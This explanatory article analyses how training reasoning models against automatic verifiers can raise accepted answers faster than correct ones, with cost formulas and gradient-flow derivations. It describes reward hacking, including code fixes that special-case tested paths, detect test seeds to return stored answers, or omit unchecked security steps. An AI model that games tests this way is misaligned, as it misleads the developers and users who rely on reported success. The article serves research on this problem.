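# The gap between verifier acceptance and true task success in reasoning models

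## What does a verifier check, and how can an accepted answer be wrong?

A verifier is an automatic check that accepts or rejects an AI model's answer. Developers use verifiers to train models and to choose among a model's answers, because a program can check far more answers than human reviewers can. The check usually covers only part of the task, so some wrong answers pass. When developers optimise a model against such a check, accepted answers can increase faster than right ones, and the cost per accepted answer then understates the cost per right answer.

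HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems that researchers use to grade code-writing models. Problem 58 asks for a function that takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) prints a ChatGPT solution that passes on three test inputs: [4,3,2,8] with an empty list, [5,3,2,8] with [3,2], and [4,3,2,8] with [3,2,4]. It fails on a fourth, [6,8,1] paired with itself. The program sorts the shared elements correctly but then returns them as a Python set, which does not preserve order. On the first three inputs, the numbers happen to come out in ascending order. HumanEval has on average fewer than ten tests per problem, and Liu and colleagues found the fault by generating several hundred more for each.

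### Reward and filter

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate work before its final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how to train one with almost no human demonstrations. A template required separate tags for the reasoning and the answer. The accuracy reward depended only on the final answer, which was either a boxed number that a rule could compare with the key or a program that a computer could run on test cases. A second reward covered the format, but nothing scored the reasoning itself. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

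*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for training in which a model earns a reward only if a check finds its answer correct.

DeepSeek-AI's training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), works in four steps. For each question the current model writes a group of n answers, 16 in DeepSeek-AI's runs. The verifier then gives each answer i a reward r_i, which in the simplest version is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. From the rewards the algorithm computes an advantage for each answer, its distance from the group average in units of the group's standard deviation:

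A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_n)) / std(r_1, …, r_n)

Last, training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the average, over the group, of

min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D

Here ρ_i is the probability of answer i under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clip function keeps that ratio within a narrow band around 1, whose width is set by ε. D measures how far the updated model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the weight of the drift penalty. Answers that score above the group average become more likely and those below it less likely, while the clipping and the penalty limit the change.

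Suppose the verifier accepts 4 of 16 answers. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. (If the verifier accepts all 16 or none, every advantage is zero and the rewards give the model no direction.) If one of the four accepted answers is wrong, it still gets +1.73, because the calculation uses only the verifier's decisions. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) makes the general point that RLVR maximises the probability of acceptance, however that probability divides between right and wrong answers.

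The other use of a verifier is to select among a model's answers without changing the model's parameters. A system can sample answers to a question until one passes and return that one. Or it can sample a fixed number N, score them all and return the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. If the verifier passes a wrong answer in the first method, or scores one highest in the second, the user receives that wrong answer.

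### What each kind of verifier leaves unchecked

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, sorts verifiers by what they compare an answer with.

Answer matchers suit tasks with a short final answer. A matcher extracts the answer, converts it to a standard form and compares it with a key, using string rules, numeric tolerances or symbolic algebra. Matchers err mostly by rejecting correct answers written differently from the key. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, give the examples of 0.5π against 90° and "3 hours" against "180 minutes". Matchers also accept some wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that found a matcher accepting answers off by one whenever the number in the key was 10,000 or larger. The key may also be wrong. Matchers don't check the derivation, so they also accept correct answers reached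 through faulty reasoning.

Executed tests show only that a program behaves as expected on the inputs someone chose. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined software fixes that had entered an open coding agent's training data because they passed their tests. One incorrect fix had a special case for the exact path that the test examined. Another detected the test's random seeds and returned answers from a stored table. A third implemented a login endpoint without its HTTPS and signature checks, which no test covered. These tests also inspect only the final state of the code. The Qwen Team (2026) point out in *The Verification Horizon* that an agent that looked up the original fix online and copied it gets the same pass as one that found the bug.

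Proof checkers belong to this second family, and they are the strictest verifiers in use. A checker such as Lean goes through a formal proof step by step and accepts it only if every step follows. It cannot check whether the formal statement means what the person who posed the problem intended. If a careless translation into Lean produces a theorem with contradictory assumptions, any conclusion follows from them, and the checker correctly accepts a proof that does not solve the original problem. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of five formal benchmarks whose 4,833 findings included such vacuous statements.

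Model judges are language models that read an answer and give a verdict, usually with a reference answer or a list of criteria to compare it against. They can recognise that 180 minutes is 3 hours, and they can grade work that nobody could write a test for. But a judge's verdict depends on an answer's wording as well as its content, and a judge can give a verdict without redoing the work. Gupta and Joshi mention judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon. Huang and colleagues therefore run a matcher first and use a judge only for the answers it rejects. This recovers many of the wrongly rejected answers, but it also lets through wrong answers that the judge accepts.

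The Qwen Team describe choosing a verifier as a trade-off among cost, fidelity to what the user wants, and resistance to gaming. Tests are cheap and fairly hard to game, but they check only a small part of what the user wants. Judges are also cheap and check more of it, but a model can exploit them as it gets stronger. Expert reviewers are faithful to the user's intent and hard to game, but they can't review at the scale of training. This is a sound rule of thumb, but Gupta and Joshi's evidence suggests applying it cautiously, because the direction of a verifier's errors depends more on what it tests and who built it than on its type. They cite one learned reward model that wrongly accepted only 2.0 percent of incorrect responses but rejected 39.2 percent of correct ones, the opposite of the usual pattern for judges.

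### Four outcomes, and two rates that are easy to confuse

Each attempt at a task ends in one of four ways. The letters below stand for shares of all attempts.

| | Correct by the reference standard | Wrong by the reference standard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | genuine success, g | accepted error, h | acceptance rate, a = g + h |
| Verifier rejects | false negative | correct rejection | 1 − a |

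The accepted-error share, q = h/a, is the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong, which Moya and colleagues call the hacked share. The false positive rate is instead the fraction of all wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and the false negative rate is the fraction of correct answers that it rejects. Papers on answer matching often report precision, which is 1 − q, and recall, which is 1 minus the false negative rate. Huang and colleagues measured precision above 99 percent and average recall of 86 percent for common mathematics matchers.

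In a hypothetical case, a verifier checks 1,000 attempts from models of different strength, accepting 5 percent of wrong answers and rejecting 10 percent of correct ones.

| Correct answers in 1,000 | Accepted and correct | Accepted and wrong | a | g | False positive rate | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 720 | 10 | 73.0% | 72.0% | 5% | 1.4% |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 22.0% | 18.0% | 5% | 18.2% |
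| 20 | 18 | 49 | 6.7% | 1.8% | 5% | 73.1% |

The verifier is the same in every row, but an accepted answer is almost certainly right on easy work and probably wrong on very hard work. This is because the model gives many more wrong answers on hard work, and the verifier accepts 5 percent of them. A false positive rate is therefore little help in deciding how far to trust an accepted answer unless we also know how often the model is right. The resources needed to get a genuine success also depend on q, so they can change a great deal even when the verifier stays the same.

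A real verifier's false positive rate depends on which wrong answers a model writes, so the fixed rate in the table is a simplification. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studies MBPP, a set of basic Python problems with about three tests each, and stresses that a weak test suite that accepts a wrong program will accept it every time it appears. The accepted errors are also concentrated in a minority of the problems. For one small model, 143 of 216 problems had none in a sample taken before training.

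Some published papers confuse the two rates. Zhang reports a "false positive rate" of 15.30 percent for MBPP but defines it as the fraction of passing programs that fail a larger set of tests, which is an accepted-error share. Gupta and Joshi, summarising the same result, write that the MBPP tests accept 15.30 percent of the samples that the larger set rejects, which would be a false positive rate in the proper sense.

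### Success by which standard?

Filling in the table above requires a standard for deciding which answers are correct. The standard may be an exact oracle (a program that computes the right answer for every input), a stronger set of tests, or a review by experts or another model. "True success" always means success by one of these standards, which can also be wrong.

Zhang's study used a larger test suite, with roughly a hundred tests per problem, to find programs that had earned a reward in training but were wrong. Zhang then audited all 2,821 programs that passed the small suite and failed the large one in the main experiment, using written rules that a person had approved. Under the first version of the rules, 68.84 percent of these programs were verifiably wrong. As the audit uncovered more faults in the tests, the figure fell to 59.91 percent and then to 47.57 percent. Problem 806, for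 example, asks for the longest run of capital letters. Its stored solution had a bug, which gave 48 of the 102 additional tests wrong expected outputs. For the string "Aaa", the expected output is 0, but the right answer is 1. Problem 771 asks whether the brackets in an expression balance, and one test uses an empty string. The problem doesn't specify the correct output for that case, so a reviewer could not judge it without adding to the task.

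Rajan's audit shows how much the measured error rate depends on the standard used to judge a fix. It compared 873 accepted software fixes with the projects' reference fixes, leaving out those that matched the reference text. Of the 873, 60.7 percent behaved differently from the reference on some input, and 19.4 percent did so on an input that the bug report describes. A model reviewed the cases in that second group and judged 6.9 percent of the 873 to be wrong fixes. It judged most of the remaining differences harmless, such as a different ordering of the output. A second model, which didn't see the first review, agreed on 6.4 percent, and at least one of the two objected to 10.5 percent. The share of accepted fixes counted as wrong therefore ranges from about 6 to 61 percent, depending on the standard. The lower figures are more believable because two good fixes often differ in ways that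 don't matter. In 15 of the cases judged harmless, the accepted fix followed the bug report more closely than the reference did. However, no person labelled any of the cases.

The right standard depends partly on what the developer wants. Gupta and Joshi note that a correct final answer based on flawed steps is an error the verifier accepted if the developer wants valid reasoning, but a success if the developer wants only the answer.

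### From Goodhart's law to verifiable rewards

The underlying worry is much older than reasoning models. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. The Qwen Team cite a 2018 paper by Manheim and Garrabrant for this principle and apply it directly to verifiers.

Skalse and colleagues formally defined this idea in 2022. As Moya and colleagues restate the definition, a proxy reward is hackable if there are two policies (ways a model chooses its answers) such that the second has a higher expected proxy reward than the first but a lower expected true reward. With acceptance as the proxy, an example would be a change of policy that raises acceptance from 50 to 60 percent while genuine success falls from 45 to 40 percent. The definition requires only that such a pair exist, not that training would lead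 from one policy to the other. A widening gap between acceptance and genuine success is not enough to meet it. If acceptance rises by ten points and genuine success by two, the share of accepted answers that are wrong may grow considerably, but the two policies don't meet the definition because genuine success has not fallen.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton, also in 2022, studied learned reward models, which are networks that developers train to predict which answers people prefer. They showed that continued optimisation against such a model eventually leads to overoptimisation, where the policy's score keeps improving after the quality it is meant to measure has stopped improving.

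It is largely true that a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker, but a verifier can still accept wrong answers because people choose the test inputs and formal statements. In HumanEval's problem 58, Python ran the faulty program exactly as written, and the chosen inputs did not expose the fault. RLVR had seemed to offer a way to avoid reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* uses rules and tests on reasoning tasks partly because neural reward models tend to invite reward hacking, and partly because of the resources needed to retrain them. Gupta and Joshi cite one paper that calls exact answer matching unhackable, and an earlier survey that says RLVR all but eliminates reward hacking because compilers and proof checkers cannot be tricked.

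## How is the cost gap defined?

The literature has no agreed definition of the cost gap. The formula below combines two published ideas. The first is a price per correct answer. The second is the division of accepted answers into right and wrong ones, which Moya and colleagues use to analyse training.

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, supply the price. They treat a language model as a producer whose product is a correct solution. Let C_m(p) be the expected cost of one attempt by model m at problem p, and R_m(p) the probability that the attempt is correct. If attempts are independent, the first correct solution takes 1/R_m(p) attempts on average. Its expected cost, the cost-of-pass, is

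v(m, p) = C_m(p) / R_m(p)

A model that costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds one time in four has a cost-of-pass of $0.40. This is the price of a correct solution only if someone can recognise it, and Erol and colleagues give an example where nobody could. They told a small model to pick random letters on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Its cost-of-pass was $0.00021 per question, compared with $8.07 for the best serious entry, which included the price of an expert for questions the model could not answer. The guesser produces a right letter every few tries, but a user with several different letters cannot tell which is correct.

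In practice an automatic check usually does the recognising, and evaluators put its pass rate in the denominator. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026), for instance, counts a run as a success when the benchmark's verifier passes it. A pass rate is an acceptance rate, a. Dividing the average cost of an attempt, c, by it gives the cost per accepted answer, c/a. The cost per genuine success is c/g, where g counts only the attempts that are both accepted and correct. The cost gap is the difference:

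c/g − c/a = c(a − g)/(a·g) = c·h/(a·g)

where h = a − g is the rate of accepted errors. The cost ratio is

(c/g) / (c/a) = a/g = 1/(1 − q)

because g = a(1 − q), with q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The cost of an attempt cancels out of the ratio, so anyone who knows q can correct a published cost per accepted answer without seeing the bill behind it.

The correction matters most when two systems are close in price. *TLA-Verus* (2026), a study of models that write formal proofs, reports costs per solved task of $0.50 for Qwen3.8-flash, $1.50 for Grok-4.5, $3.65 for Opus-5 and $8.37 for Sonnet-5. If all of Grok's accepted solutions were correct, two thirds of Qwen's would have to be wrong for the two models to cost the same per correct solution. If Grok had cost only 10 percent more than Qwen, 9 percent of Qwen's would have been enough.

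### A worked example

Suppose each attempt costs $1 and a developer optimises a model against a verifier. The bottom row shows a variant in which training raises acceptance by the same amount but true success falls.

| | a | g | h | q | c/a | c/g | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 10% | $2.50 | $2.78 | $0.28 | 1.11 |
| After | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 40% | $1.25 | $2.08 | $0.83 | 1.67 |
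| After, variant | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 62.5% | $1.25 | $3.33 | $2.08 | 2.67 |

The optimisation halved the developer's cost per accepted answer but cut the cost per genuine success by only a quarter, from $2.78 to $2.08.

The difference between the apparent and real savings could easily change a decision about whether to train. If the training run cost $100,000, an apparent saving of $1.25 per accepted answer would recover that cost after 80,000 accepted answers, which take 100,000 attempts. The real saving is about $0.69 per genuine success, so the developer needs 144,000 genuine successes, which take 300,000 attempts.

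In the variant, the developer sees the same $1.25 per accepted answer, but a genuine success now costs 20 percent more than before training. With acceptance at 0.80, the real cost stays below its old level only if g stays above 0.36, which means that fewer than 55 percent of accepted answers are wrong. That threshold assumes that an attempt still costs $1. If training also makes the model write longer answers, c rises, and the real cost falls only if g rises by a larger factor than c.

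### Two senses of "faster"

Acceptance (a) can rise faster than genuine success (g) in percentage points, which raises h, or in proportion, which raises q and the cost ratio. Both happen in the worked example, but h can also rise while q falls. If a goes from 0.20 to 0.80 and g from 0.15 to 0.68, accepted errors increase from 5 to 12 percent of attempts (h), but their share of accepted answers (q) falls from 25 to 15 percent, and the cost ratio falls from 1.33 to 1.18.

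Moya and colleagues note that q can fall while h grows, so they design their correction to training to reduce h. This suits a developer who worries about how many wrong answers will be accepted in a fixed number of attempts. But q is the relevant number for someone who wants to know how misleading a quoted price is. Because h = q·a, h always rises when q and acceptance both rise, but h and acceptance can also rise without a rise in q, as the example shows.

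The dollar gap can also mislead by shrinking when a larger share of accepted answers is wrong. At $1 per attempt, a weak model with a = 0.10 and g = 0.09 costs $10.00 per accepted answer and $11.11 per genuine success, a gap of $1.11. After training, a = 0.80 and g = 0.60, so the costs are $1.25 and $1.67. The gap falls to $0.42, even though q, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, rises from 10 to 25 percent. The gap equals the cost per accepted answer multiplied by h/g, the number of accepted errors per genuine success. Here h/g tripled, but the gap shrank because the cost per accepted answer fell to an eighth of its earlier value. A developer who tracked only the dollar gap would wrongly conclude that the verifier had become more trustworthy. Reports should also include the ratio of the two costs, which rose from 1.11 to 1.33 as the share of errors increased.

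### Correct answers that the verifier rejects

The probability R in the cost-of-pass, written r here, covers every correct attempt, including those a verifier would reject. If the verifier rejects a fraction f of correct answers, the share of attempts that are both correct and accepted is g = r(1 − f), and c/g is at least as large as the cost-of-pass c/r. Moya and colleagues assume f is zero, which makes the two equal.

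Real answer matchers fall short of that assumption. Suppose a model is right on 60 percent of attempts at $1 each, and a matcher checks its answers with 99 percent precision and the 86 percent recall that Huang and colleagues found. Then g is 0.516 and a is about 0.521. An accepted answer costs $1.92 and a genuine success $1.94, so the cost gap is two cents. But the cost-of-pass is $1.67. The matcher's false rejections add $0.27 to the cost of each genuine success, far more than its false acceptances do, and the cost gap doesn't include any of that $0.27.

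Choosing a verifier by minimising the gap alone would therefore be a mistake. A check that rejected nearly everything could have a cost ratio of 1 and still make each success very expensive. A buyer wants to reduce the cost per success, c/g, and the gap measures how far c/a is from it.

False rejections also affect how to interpret other measures of verifier error. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) records a signed gap, the average of the verifier's score minus the true reward. When both are 0 or 1, this gap equals h minus the share of attempts that are correct but rejected, so the two kinds of error offset each other. For the matcher above, the gap would be about −0.08, even though some accepted answers are wrong. The paper also reports the average absolute difference, in which the two kinds of error add up.

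### Averages and tasks that are never solved

Costs per success vary widely between tasks, and there are two reasonable ways to average them. One is to divide total cost by total successes, which suits a stream of interchangeable work. The other is to take the mean of the tasks' separate costs per success, which suits a list of jobs that all have to be done. Suppose two tasks cost $1 per attempt, one with g = 0.9 and the other with g = 0.1. If a system attempts both equally often, half its attempts succeed, and a success costs $2 on average. If the user needs each task solved once, the expected costs are $1.11 and $10, a mean of $5.56 per task.

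Erol and colleagues average the cost-of-pass over problems. When a model never solves a problem, R is zero and the cost-of-pass is infinite, so a single such problem would make the mean infinite. They avoid this by using a human expert wherever the expert is cheaper. On the 2024 AIME, this reverses which of two models is cheaper. Llama-3.1-8B cost $0.00022 per attempt and was right 12.5 percent of the time, while OpenAI's o1 cost $0.52 and was right 72.5 percent of the time. Dividing average cost by average accuracy gives $0.0018 per correct answer for Llama and $0.72 for o1, which makes Llama 400 times cheaper. With the expert available at $20 per problem, the mean cost is $15.33 for Llama and $2.85 for o1. Llama's mean comes almost entirely from hiring the expert for 23 of the 30 problems.

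This remedy depends on somebody knowing that the model has failed. If all of a model's attempts at a task are wrong but the verifier accepts half of them, the cost per accepted answer might be only $2 while the cost per genuine success is infinite. Nobody calls the expert, because the task looks solved. Accepted errors clustered in Zhang's MBPP study, so such tasks are a real possibility. A pooled ratio hides them among the tasks on which the verifier works well.

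Whether a task belongs in the "never solved" group also depends partly on how many times it was attempted. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes. Qwen3.8-27B passed 51.70 percent of single attempts, which suggests about two attempts per success. But it solved only 89.35 percent of the tasks at least once, leaving 54 unsolved. Twenty failures in a row are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a success rate of up to about 14 percent, so we can conclude only that a success on such a task probably takes at least seven attempts on average.

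The company Irregular, which tests AI models' hacking abilities, recommends in its article *When Success Rates Mislead* that evaluators report how much they spent on a task before giving up. A task still unsolved after $10,000 of attempts is very different from one abandoned after $2.

### What belongs in the cost of an attempt

The cost of a success must include the cost of failed attempts. Irregular proposes expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones. This is cost-of-pass estimated from a batch of runs. On one cryptography challenge, a model succeeded in 1.7 percent of runs at an average of $3.81 per run, giving $224 per success. The successful runs cost only $2.87 each, less than the average, because the model stops when it reaches the goal, while a failing run continues to the limit.

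Li, Gunawardena and Li (2026), in *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, separate these costs explicitly. They measured agents running on an organisation's own hardware and counted energy, tokens and time as well as success. If a run passes with probability p, the expected energy per solved task is

E_success = E_pass + ((1 − p)/p) · E_fail

The same formula holds for tokens or hours. They add a condition that most cost comparisons leave unstated: an independent check must recognise each failed run as a failure, and the formula does not cover a wrong result that the check accepts. Covering it requires a third term. If c_G, c_H and c_N are the average costs of a genuine success, an accepted error and a rejected attempt, then

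c/g = c_G + (h/g)·c_H + ((1 − a)/g)·c_N

The middle term is the money spent producing accepted errors. The c/a calculation counts this money as if it had been spent on successes. If satisfying the tests costs less than doing the task, c_H will be lower than c_G, and a shift towards accepted errors will also reduce the average cost per attempt. The cost per accepted answer then falls because more answers are accepted and each attempt costs less on average, even though the work has not improved.

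Erol and colleagues count only input and output tokens in their main results, but their framework has room for tool fees, waiting time, verification and a share of fixed costs such as training. Verification can change which system looks cheapest. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Precise but Uncoupled*, compared ways of organising several copies of one model on 4,181 olympiad-level mathematics problems. A pipeline with a planner, a solver and a reviewer used about 400,000 tokens and 2.19 verifier calls per problem, and passed 85.2 percent. A group discussion in which all three participants had to approve the answer used about 616,000 tokens but only 1.35 calls, and passed 89.2 percent. If a verifier call costs as much as λ tokens, the cost per solved problem is

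(tokens + λ × verifier calls) / pass rate

If verification is free, the pipeline uses fewer tokens per solved problem, about 470,000 against 691,000. It uses more if each verification call takes the equivalent of more than roughly 210,000 tokens. That is far more than an answer matcher should need, but it is plausible for a long simulation or an expert's review. These figures count a problem as solved when a language model accepted the answer, so some of the solutions may be wrong. When two other models graded the same answers, pairs of graders disagreed on 3.4 to 5.8 percent of them.

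Human review deserves particular care, because its cost depends on the accepted-error share. Suppose an expert checks every accepted answer at a price k and always judges correctly. The cost per genuine success becomes

(c + a·k)/g = c/g + k/(1 − q)

In the worked example with k = $5, optimisation raises the total from $8.33 to $10.42. It makes the model's work cheaper but gives the expert more wrong answers to read for every right one. Any review price above $1.25 cancels the saving in this example. The expert's wage is a cost of finding errors, and c/g does not include the separate loss from acting on errors that nobody finds.

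The cost c must include the same items in c/a and c/g. If the cost per accepted answer covered only tokens, but the cost per genuine success also covered tools and staff, the added cost of tools and staff would look like a result of the verifier's mistakes.

### Related measures with similar names

*NOVA* (2026), a theoretical study of scientific discovery with AI, uses a measure similar to the cost per genuine success. Its "cost per reliable marginal discovery" is the cost of generating and checking a candidate, divided by the rate of new genuine discoveries minus the rate of false positives. In the notation used above this is roughly c/(g − h), so each accepted error cancels one success. In the worked example it doubles from $3.13 to $6.25, although c/g falls by a quarter. In the variant, where errors outnumber successes, it becomes negative and can't be read as a price. Subtracting errors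 one for one is reasonable if a false discovery does about as much harm as a true one does good, which is true for some uses and far from true for others. It seems better to measure production cost and harm separately.

The "Goodhart gap" of Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, measures divergence over the course of training, without any prices. At each step t they divide the average proxy reward by the size of its starting value, do the same for the true reward, and subtract:

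G(t) = r_proxy(t)/(|r_proxy(0)| + ε) − r_true(t)/(|r_true(0)| + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With acceptance as the proxy and genuine success as the true reward, the worked example gives 0.80/0.40 − 0.48/0.36, or about 0.67. A positive value means that acceptance has grown by a larger factor than genuine success, so it corresponds to a rise in q. But G always starts at zero if both starting values are comfortably positive, and errors that the verifier already accepted before training do not register. The 10 percent of accepted answers that were wrong at the outset leave no trace in it.

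Sahoo and colleagues also add up the positive part of the gap over the run to get the area under the Goodhart curve. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model at three strengths of a setting meant to keep it close to its original behaviour, then optimised each version against learned reward models while tracking accuracy on school mathematics problems. The areas were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, with the largest at the most cautious setting. This is weak evidence for their conclusion that caution makes reward hacking worse, because there are only three conditions and in one of them the gap reached about −3 million. A starting accuracy of zero could produce that value, since dividing a later accuracy of 0.36 by an ε of about 0.00000012 gives 3 million. They also interpret the mostly negative gap as the proxy overestimating true performance, but under their definition a negative gap means that the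 true reward grew more than the proxy did, relative to their starting values. Acceptance and genuine success rates do not need this normalisation because both are measured on the same scale from 0 to 1.

Two other gaps concern what people are able to verify. The "verification gap" in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) is the lack of sound, cheap and manipulation-resistant verifiers outside formal domains such as proofs, program execution and games. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, define a "measurability gap" as a difference between two shares of all tasks:

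Δm = m_A − m_H

Here m_A is the share of tasks that AI agents can do for less than a human wage, and m_H is the share whose results a human can check within the verification budget. If agents could affordably do 60 percent of tasks and people could affordably check 35 percent, the measurability gap would be 25 percentage points. The gap does not include an acceptance rate, and converting it into dollars per success would require knowing how agents perform on the tasks in question. Because it is the difference between two totals, it can be zero even when the tasks that agents can do and the tasks that people can check do not overlap.

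Another quantity in the same model, X_A, is closer to the accepted-error rate. Catalini and colleagues define it as the volume of agents' work that is both unverified and misaligned with what people wanted, and they describe it as output that passes automated tests but doesn't do what was originally intended. They calculate it as (1 − τ)(1 − s_v)L_a, where L_a is the total amount of agents' work, s_v is the share of tasks that agents can affordably do and humans can affordably check, and τ is the degree of alignment. The formula leaves out accepted errors in verified work, which can occur whenever the check is imperfect.

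## Why can training raise acceptance faster than correctness?

RLVR rewards acceptance, a = g + h, regardless of how a divides between correct answers and accepted errors. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that any policy giving only accepted answers earns the maximum reward, however it divides its probability among them. They study why trained models lose variety, and treat every accepted answer as correct. But their proof uses only acceptance, so it also implies that a model that always gives the same accepted error earns as much reward as one that is always right.

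This indifference would matter less if training raised g and h in proportion. Moya and colleagues work out when it does not.

### Acceptance, correctness and the share of errors

Moya and colleagues replace real training with gradient flow, which is gradient ascent with infinitely small steps and no sampling noise. If θ stands for the model's parameters, then

dθ/dt = ∇a(θ), and therefore da/dt = ‖∇a‖² ≥ 0

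Acceptance can never fall under this rule. To find out what happens to correctness, write g = a(1 − q) and differentiate:

dg/dt = (1 − q)·da/dt − a·dq/dt

The first term is the correctness gained by accepting more answers while the share of errors among them stays the same. The second is the correctness lost because that share grows. Acceptance grows faster than correctness in percentage points whenever h rises, and in proportion whenever q rises.

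Moya and colleagues' Proposition 3.1 says that a run contains a stretch where acceptance rises and correctness falls if and only if, at some moment,

a·dq/dt > (1 − q)·da/dt

This inequality is dg/dt < 0 rearranged. The proposition also establishes that the reward must be rising at that moment, because under gradient flow the parameters move only when ∇a is nonzero, and this movement increases acceptance. So a fall in correctness always comes with a rise in reward, which is reward hacking as Skalse and colleagues defined it.

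The condition is easier to meet late in training. In the previous section's worked example, training began with a = 0.40 and q = 10 percent. At that point, correctness falls only if q rises by more than (1 − q)/a = 2.25 points for every point that acceptance rises. By the end, with a = 0.80 and q = 40 percent, the threshold is only 0.75 points.

The analysis assumes that the verifier and the mix of tasks stay fixed, so a wrong answer that passes once will always pass. It also assumes that the verifier rejects no correct answer and that training follows the exact gradient.

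The second assumption matters little here, because g counts only correct answers that the verifier accepts, and the equations hold for those even if the assumption fails. They don't describe what happens to correct answers that the verifier rejects. The third assumption departs further from practice, because developers use sampled answers, finite steps and optimisers such as Adam. In one small simulation, Moya and colleagues took finite steps along the exact gradient, and the results stayed within roughly 0.01 of the flow even at the largest step size, but the simulation left out sampling noise.

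### Three answers with separate parameters

Take a task with one correct answer, one accepted error and one rejected answer. The model has a separate adjustable score for each, θ_G, θ_H and θ_N, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

g = e^θ_G / (e^θ_G + e^θ_H + e^θ_N)

and likewise for the other two. Raising θ_G slightly increases g at the rate g(1 − g) and reduces h at the rate g·h. The net effect on acceptance is g(1 − g) − g·h = g(1 − a). By the same steps, the effect of θ_H is h(1 − a). Gradient flow moves each score at exactly these rates. Since log(h/g) = θ_H − θ_G,

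d/dt log(h/g) = (h − g)(1 − a)

The verifier rewards the errors it accepts as much as correct answers, so training more often reinforces whichever the model gives more often. The share of these errors therefore grows only if they already outnumber correct answers.

Two other groups found the same rule while studying loss of variety. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) derive it for any two answers with equal reward in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. Lochab and colleagues derive a version for GRPO with sampled answers, in which the expected change in the log-ratio is again proportional to the difference between the two probabilities.

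The three-answer equations have an exact solution because θ_G + θ_H + θ_N and e^(−θ_H) − e^(−θ_G) both stay constant. The four runs below all start at 40 percent acceptance.

| q at start | g at start | g when a = 90% | q when a = 90% | g when a = 99% | q when a = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 87.1% | 3.2% | 98.0% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 20% | 45.0% | 50.0% | 49.5% | 50.0% |
| 55% | 18% | 34.6% | 61.6% | 26.9% | 72.8% |
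| 90% | 4% | 2.9% | 96.8% | 1.0% | 99.0% |

In the first row, training nearly eliminates the error even though the verifier never rejects it, but h first rises from 4.0 to about 4.3 percent. The third row is more worrying for a developer because correctness almost doubles while acceptance climbs to 90 percent, then falls nearly eight points while acceptance climbs to 99. Someone who tracked only the acceptance rate would see steady progress in all four runs.

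The tie in the second row would not last in practice. Lochab and colleagues simulated a small softmax policy with equally likely accepted answers, and random sampling differences were enough to make it collapse onto an arbitrary one. Recovering from such a collapse is difficult because training cannot reinforce an answer it doesn't sample. If the probability of a correct answer has fallen to 0.5 percent, only about 8 percent of groups of 16 samples will contain it.

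The condition h > g also applies only when there is one answer of each kind. With several, the comparison is between individual answers rather than totals. Suppose a model gives 36 different correct answers with probability 1 percent each, one accepted error with probability 4 percent, and a single rejected answer otherwise. Initially, 10 percent of its accepted answers are wrong. Because the error is four times as common as any one correct answer, q rises to about 15 percent by the time acceptance reaches 99 percent. A shortcut that always produces the same answer therefore has an advantage over correct solutions that vary a lot.

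*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes the same winner-take-all pattern among correct answers but reaches a much more optimistic conclusion about wrong ones. It models verifier errors as random, so a wrong answer passes only some of the time, and wrong answers die out as long as correct ones pass more often. The accepted errors that Moya and colleagues describe pass every time, so they don't have this disadvantage.

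### What changes when answers share parameters

A neural network does not have a separate score for each answer, so a change that makes one answer more likely also affects the probability of others. The share of errors can then grow even if it starts well below one half.

Moya and colleagues' general formula uses three vectors. Let s_G be the gradient of log g, which is the direction in parameter space that raises the probability of correct answers fastest in proportion. Let s_H and s_N be the same for accepted errors and rejected answers. The reward gradient can be written in two ways, as a[(1 − q)s_G + q·s_H] and as −(1 − a)s_N. Combining them gives

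∇a = a(1 − a)[(1 − q)s_G + q·s_H − s_N]

In other words, training moves the model towards its accepted answers and away from its rejected ones. The log-odds of error against correct change at the rate (s_H − s_G)·∇a, which works out as

d/dt log(h/g) = a(1 − a)[(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖²]

By Proposition 3.2, q grows if and only if the expression in square brackets is positive.

The first term in the brackets, the "correctness-to-hack leakage", is positive when the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours errors over correct answers, and negative when it favours correct answers over errors. The second term, the "hack bias", is never negative, because errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted answers. It grows with q if the vectors stay the same.

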